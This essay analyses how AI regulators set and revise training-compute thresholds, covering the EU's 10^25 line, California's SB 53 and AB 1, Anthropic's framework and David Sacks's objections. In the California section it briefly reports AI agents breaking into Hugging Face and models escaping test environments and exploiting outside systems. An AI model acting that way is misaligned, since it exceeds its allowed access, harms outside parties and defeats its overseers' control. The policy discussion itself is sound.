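By July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). France had an obvious interest, because Epoch AI's list includes two models from Mistral, at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25. But experts without a national company to protect also supported revising the threshold, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

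The Commission planned to brief member governments on the update at a meeting on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules, which may be why the 2026 omnibus did not change the threshold. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing it, although Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. The threshold was still 10^25 in December.

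The delay may have spared the Commission a mistake. In 2025, a count of models seemed to support raising the threshold to 10^26, the figure in the Council's draft of November 2023. According to McCandlish, this would have removed the presumption from most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The Commission could have designated those models individually, but it would have had to justify each designation.

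### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

Anthropic (2026) proposed a way to lower the compute line without covering small companies. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, recommends that duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic also acknowledges that dangerous models may eventually need less compute, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

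Using two tests partly resolves the conflict between catching too many models and too few. The compute line can be low enough to include efficient models from large companies, because the money test keeps small developers out. But a small company with a very dangerous model would have no duties, however much compute it had used.

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates attacked it as too weak. They objected that it set no standards for outside evaluators and made a dangerous model hard to block, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked its reach instead. He titled a post "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" and warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley",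 as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, saying that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading models and that small firms would find compliance costs harder to bear than large ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. This is a good objection to a 10^25 threshold alone, since a training run of that size cost only about $10 million at Clark's 2024 prices. It is much weaker against the June framework, under which a startup with $50 million in revenue and an ordinary research budget would have no duties.

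### Two accounts of the frontier

Sacks put the training compute of leading models at about 10^27. Four days later, McCandlish said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used less than 10^26. If Sacks is right, leading models use about 100 times as much compute as a 10^25 threshold, but the models McCandlish described used less than 10 times as much.

Both men could be right if Sacks meant only the very largest models. The largest run that Epoch AI had recorded by July 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, gives an estimate closer to Sacks's figure. It assumes a cluster of about 200,000 H100 chips running for three months at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed, which would perform 1.3 × 10^27 operations. From this it suggests about 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos and another 2026 model known as Spud. The calculation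 shows only that a leading company could have trained a model of that size.

Each side also had an interest in its figure. Sacks argued that a 10^25 threshold would cover models far below the frontier, and Anthropic argued that 10^26 would miss some frontier models. Neither gave training-compute totals for named models, so legislators have to choose between thresholds a factor of ten apart without knowing to within a factor of ten how much compute the leading models used.

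### California and the Hugging Face attack

California's dispute began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That threshold is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which is separate from the compute line. For example, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

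McCandlish blamed the compute threshold, but the definition of an incident would have been an obstacle even for a model far above 10^26. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill had the same compute threshold, so its main advantage was its stronger duties.

On 18 November California published a report by its Government Operations Agency, written with advice from outside experts. The Governor cited dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The recommendations his office listed include wider incident reporting, independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and a power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI, but no new compute figure. One calls for baseline standards for all AI companies, which would need no compute threshold.

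AB 1, introduced on 7 December, would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, according to *RTFB* by Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of her bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the reporting threshold. The bill would expand the definition of an incident to cover loss-of-control incidents like the summer's, which developers would have to report within 24 hours. All frontier developers would have some duties, but the strictest, including hosting state-appointed evaluators inside the company, would apply only to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

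The Commission can change its threshold on its own but had not done so after three years. California needs a new statute to change its threshold, yet a serious proposal to do so appeared within a year of SB 53 taking effect. A highly visible incident and a change in political mood seem to have mattered more than how easy the threshold was to change legally.

### Moves by whole powers of ten

AB 1 and Anthropic's framework both propose exactly 10^25, rather than 2 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25. Sacks also described the gap between the line and the frontier in powers of ten. A preference for round numbers therefore seems to limit the options people consider when they revise a threshold, as it did when they first set one. This makes revisions large, since each tenfold step changes the forecast number of covered models about threefold.

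If AB 1 passes, California will use the EU's threshold of 10^25. That would be some evidence that 10^25 has become a focal point, particularly as SB 53 tells state officials to consider thresholds used elsewhere. But Bauer-Kahan might have chosen it only because it is the next power of ten below 10^26. The response of New York and Illinois, which still use 10^26, would be better evidence.

### Whether one change invites the next

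Unlike a smaller cut, a cut to 10^25 has an obvious stopping place, and AB 1's supporters can point to the EU's law to explain it. But if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10^25 operations in December 2026 will need only 10^24 by early 2029, and the same argument will then support another tenfold cut. Leaving the threshold unchanged would not reassure Sacks either, because a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, even if no legislature amends it.

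An earlier American rule shows that a threshold can be raised repeatedly when the reason for raising it keeps recurring. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers to countries such as China, Russia and India, and measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary machines soon approached the limit. Between 1999 and 2002 the government raised the limit for military buyers five times, from 2,000 to 190,000, as each new generation of computers made the previous limit outdated. The intermediate limits included 6,500 and 28,000, so neither the government nor the exporters needed a power of ten to settle on a new limit.

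A legislature could avoid repeated bargaining by publishing a rule for future changes to the threshold. The parties would then defend the rule instead of the current number. This would work only if everyone could tell what the rule requires and the rule still served the law's purpose when conditions changed.

### A scheduled change

The simplest rule is a schedule of thresholds written into the law. It is precise and public, and developers can look up next year's threshold before they plan a training run. Most of the thresholds will not be round numbers, but that should matter little once the statute has fixed them.

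It is difficult to decide whether to raise or lower a threshold. It has to rise with the largest training runs, which grew about 4.5-fold a year up to 2024, to cover roughly the same number of leading models each year. But algorithms also improve, perhaps threefold a year, so a threshold meant to keep covering the same dangerous capability has to fall.

| Date | Rising 4.5-fold a year | Fixed | Falling threefold a year |
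|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| December 2027 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| December 2028 | 2 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| December 2029 | 9.1 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After three years the two schedules differ by a factor of about 2,500. Legislators can agree on a fixed threshold for a while without agreeing on the law's purpose, but they would have to settle that disagreement to agree on a schedule for changing it.

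A schedule can also be based on a bad forecast. If the EU had started its threshold at 10^25 in December 2023 and raised it 4.5-fold a year, it would have reached 9.1 × 10^26 by December 2026. That is more compute than was used to train most of the Claude models released that year, and more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so the strictest class might have been almost empty.

### A line that follows the largest models

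Kumar and Manning also examined thresholds that depend on the largest training run to date. A regulator could announce every three months that its rules cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one. They forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, while the number above a fixed threshold would keep rising.

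A short calculation shows where that stability comes from. Let s be the largest run's share of all training compute in a year. In Kumar and Manning's central case, models within a factor of ten of the largest receive 90 percent of the total. If those models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one uses about 39 percent as much as the largest. Their number is then

0.9 / (0.39 × s) ≈ 2.3 / s

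The middle of Kumar and Manning's range for s is about 16 percent, which gives about 15 models. A share of 5 percent would give 46, and 50 percent would give fewer than 5. The forecast stays flat because they assumed no trend in s after 2025. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, so a regulator should expect the number to vary considerably from year to year.

The rule's main weakness is that it depends on a number companies keep secret. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the line would be 5 × 10^25. If it used 10^27, the line would be 10^26, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would be exempt. A company could also free its smaller rivals from regulation by training a much larger model, even if the rivals' new models were as dangerous as ones the rules had covered before.

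A rule covering the 10 or 20 largest models would fix the regulator's workload. But a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what its competitors trained in the meantime. The regulator would also have to decide what counts as one model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's R1 and the V3 model it was built on as one. If a law counted such versions separately, a few companies could fill the list with variants and leave everyone else unregulated.

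SB 27, a California bill introduced on the same day as AB 1, would cap the share of a company's computing that goes to AI research and development, according to Mowshowitz. This limit would not depend on the size of any single run, but it would require the state to see how a company uses all its chips.

### A line tied to 2024 performance

Early versions of SB 1047 were meant to cover the same level of capability over time. They covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. As algorithms improved, the second test would have covered ever smaller training runs without further action by the legislature.

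This clause would have followed the bill's purpose more closely than any fixed number, but developers would have struggled to apply it. The draft in LegiPlex, a legislative database, required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about a covered model. The developer would have had to predict how an unfinished model would compare with a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Apparently no such model existed, as the first that Epoch AI believes exceeded 10^26 was Grok-3, released in February 2025.

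Legislators dropped the performance clause, and the final bill used the $100 million cost test instead. The clause's main advantage was that it would have lowered the effective threshold over time, whereas the cost test would have raised it.

### Thresholds in dollars

Revenue thresholds avoid some of these difficulties, because companies already keep audited accounts and better algorithms do not change what a dollar of revenue means. Revenue thresholds are at least as round as compute thresholds. AB 1's threshold for research spending, $100 million, is exactly a tenth of the one in Anthropic's framework. A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists a valuation of $10 billion, $1 billion in capital raised, $500 million each in research spending and revenue, 500 employees, and 10^26 operations. The initiative provides for adjustment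 by regulation only for the compute figure, which suggests that the drafters expected it to go out of date first.

A company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, so these thresholds work better as a second test than as a replacement for compute. They are more useful as an example of how to change a number. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year, to the nearest $100, according to AGORA. At 3 percent inflation, $100 million would have become $103 million after a year and $106,090,000 after two. The figure would soon have stopped being round, but nobody would have read the change as a concession. The United States has adjusted its income-tax brackets the same way since 1985, usually with little argument.

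Inflation adjustment works because a public agency publishes a precise price index that all sides accept. Compute has no equivalent. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from less than twofold to more than fivefold, and the size of the largest training run is a trade secret. If a formula for adjusting the threshold relied on either figure, people would argue about that figure instead. A formula would become more practical if regulators collected and published reliable compute totals.

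Until then, a fixed review date may work better as a stopping place than a formula. Everyone would know when the number could change and could resist demands to change it earlier. SB 1047's fallback, which kept the old definition until an agency replaced it, also made clear what would happen if nobody acted. Article 51(3) sets no date, so until there is a decision, European companies won't know whether to plan for the current line or a higher one. SB 53 does set a date for advice, and the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due less than four weeks after AB 1 was introduced.
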